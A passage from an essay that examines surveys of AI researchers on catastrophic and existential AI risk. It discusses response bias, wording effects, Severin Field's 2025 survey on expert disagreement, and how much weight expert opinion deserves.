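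Some of the best-known signatories had changed their minds, but for another reason. Bengio says he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He wasn't hiding a worry during those years. He became worried because of ChatGPT, not a petition, when he realized that AI was much further along than he had assumed.

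Bengio's story suggests a distortion that anonymous surveys can't correct. Anonymity helps researchers who are afraid to say what they believe, but not those who have talked themselves out of worrying about AI, because they will sincerely give the wrong answer. By his own account, Bengio would have sincerely given a reassuring answer in 2021. The same process could work in reverse for someone whose salary and friendships depend on the danger being real.

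It's less clear whether AI researchers misjudge what their colleagues think. Showing pluralistic ignorance requires asking people both what they think and what they believe others think. Peter Andre and colleagues did this in 125 countries and found that 69 percent of people were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but the average guess was 43 percent. The closest equivalent for AI comes from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10 percent said "a lot", 46 percent said "a moderate amount" and 44 percent said "not much". The question was about dates, not danger, and the answers didn't show in which direction researchers disagreed, so they can't establish whether worried researchers underestimate how many others share their concern.

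### How good are the surveys?

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction. A researcher who sounds optimistic in public may therefore be sincere and still believe there is a risk of catastrophe that would be unacceptable in air travel.

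Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If 38 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if none of the others would have done the same, to 91 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but a large sample does not narrow that range.

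The answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so many of these researchers can't have had a settled opinion on either.

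In autumn 2023, their combined forecast gave AI even odds of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and to solve long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems within 27. AI solved two of those problems about three years later. As in the forecasting tournaments, experts badly underestimated progress. That doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger, but it is a reason not to treat their 5 percent as a measurement.

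### Do skeptics know less, or do believers choose the subject?

In a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined what separates worried experts from unworried ones. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

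| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
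| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |

If these answers are typical, an academic who expresses some concern about catastrophe has little to fear from colleagues. Someone who puts P(doom) at 90 percent might be received less warmly, since more than two in five respondents thought people exaggerate the risks.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. About 63 percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the doom argument's fourth premise. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism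 may come from not knowing the research.

Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to calling the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so either answer accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were very worried, so a good part of the correlation could come from them. The most concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, and a skeptic could say that they fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

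The main rival explanation is that people who are already worried choose to study the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried, that half of the worried ones and 5 percent of the others read about AI safety, and that the reading changes nobody's mind. The readers are then 50 worried people and 45 others, so about 53 percent of readers are worried, compared with under 6 percent of non-readers.

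Philosophy has a well-known example of such a gap. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 15 percent accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Religious people are presumably more likely to take up the subject, and few people would conclude that the other philosophers are atheists only because they haven't studied the arguments.

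Field's survey included a small experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. If unfamiliarity with the arguments explained much of the skepticism, the warnings should have raised concern. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. But the skeptical forecasters who spent eight weeks on the arguments in 2023 hardly changed their views either, which makes unfamiliarity less likely to be the main cause.

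### How much should expert opinion count?

No expert has had feedback on predictions about superintelligence. AI researchers' expertise is in today's systems, which is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligence and to how reliably training gives a system its goals. They have no special knowledge of how governments would react or who would win a conflict.

Their 2,778 answers also aren't independent evidence, because researchers read the same papers and heard the same famous colleagues. Suppose this level of worry would be twice as likely if the danger were serious as if it were negligible. That seems a reasonable guess for people who understand the technology but can't test the conclusion. Someone who had put the risk at 1 percent before considering expert opinion should then raise it to about 2 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should raise it to about 18 percent.

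The surveys show that some experts take the danger seriously, not just outsiders and eccentrics. They can't establish that the risk is 5 percent, or that the more worried specialists in AI safety must be right because they know the arguments best.

Changes of mind would be better evidence than the number of experts on each side, especially when they go against a person's interests. Bengio's counts for more than the opinion of someone who entered the field already afraid, because he had strong reasons to keep believing his work was harmless. But a famous scientist who becomes alarmed may be invited to address the UN Security Council, while a safety researcher who stops worrying and takes another job is likely to go unnoticed. A survey could follow the same few hundred researchers for several years, including those who leave the field, to find out how many changed their minds in each direction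 and why.
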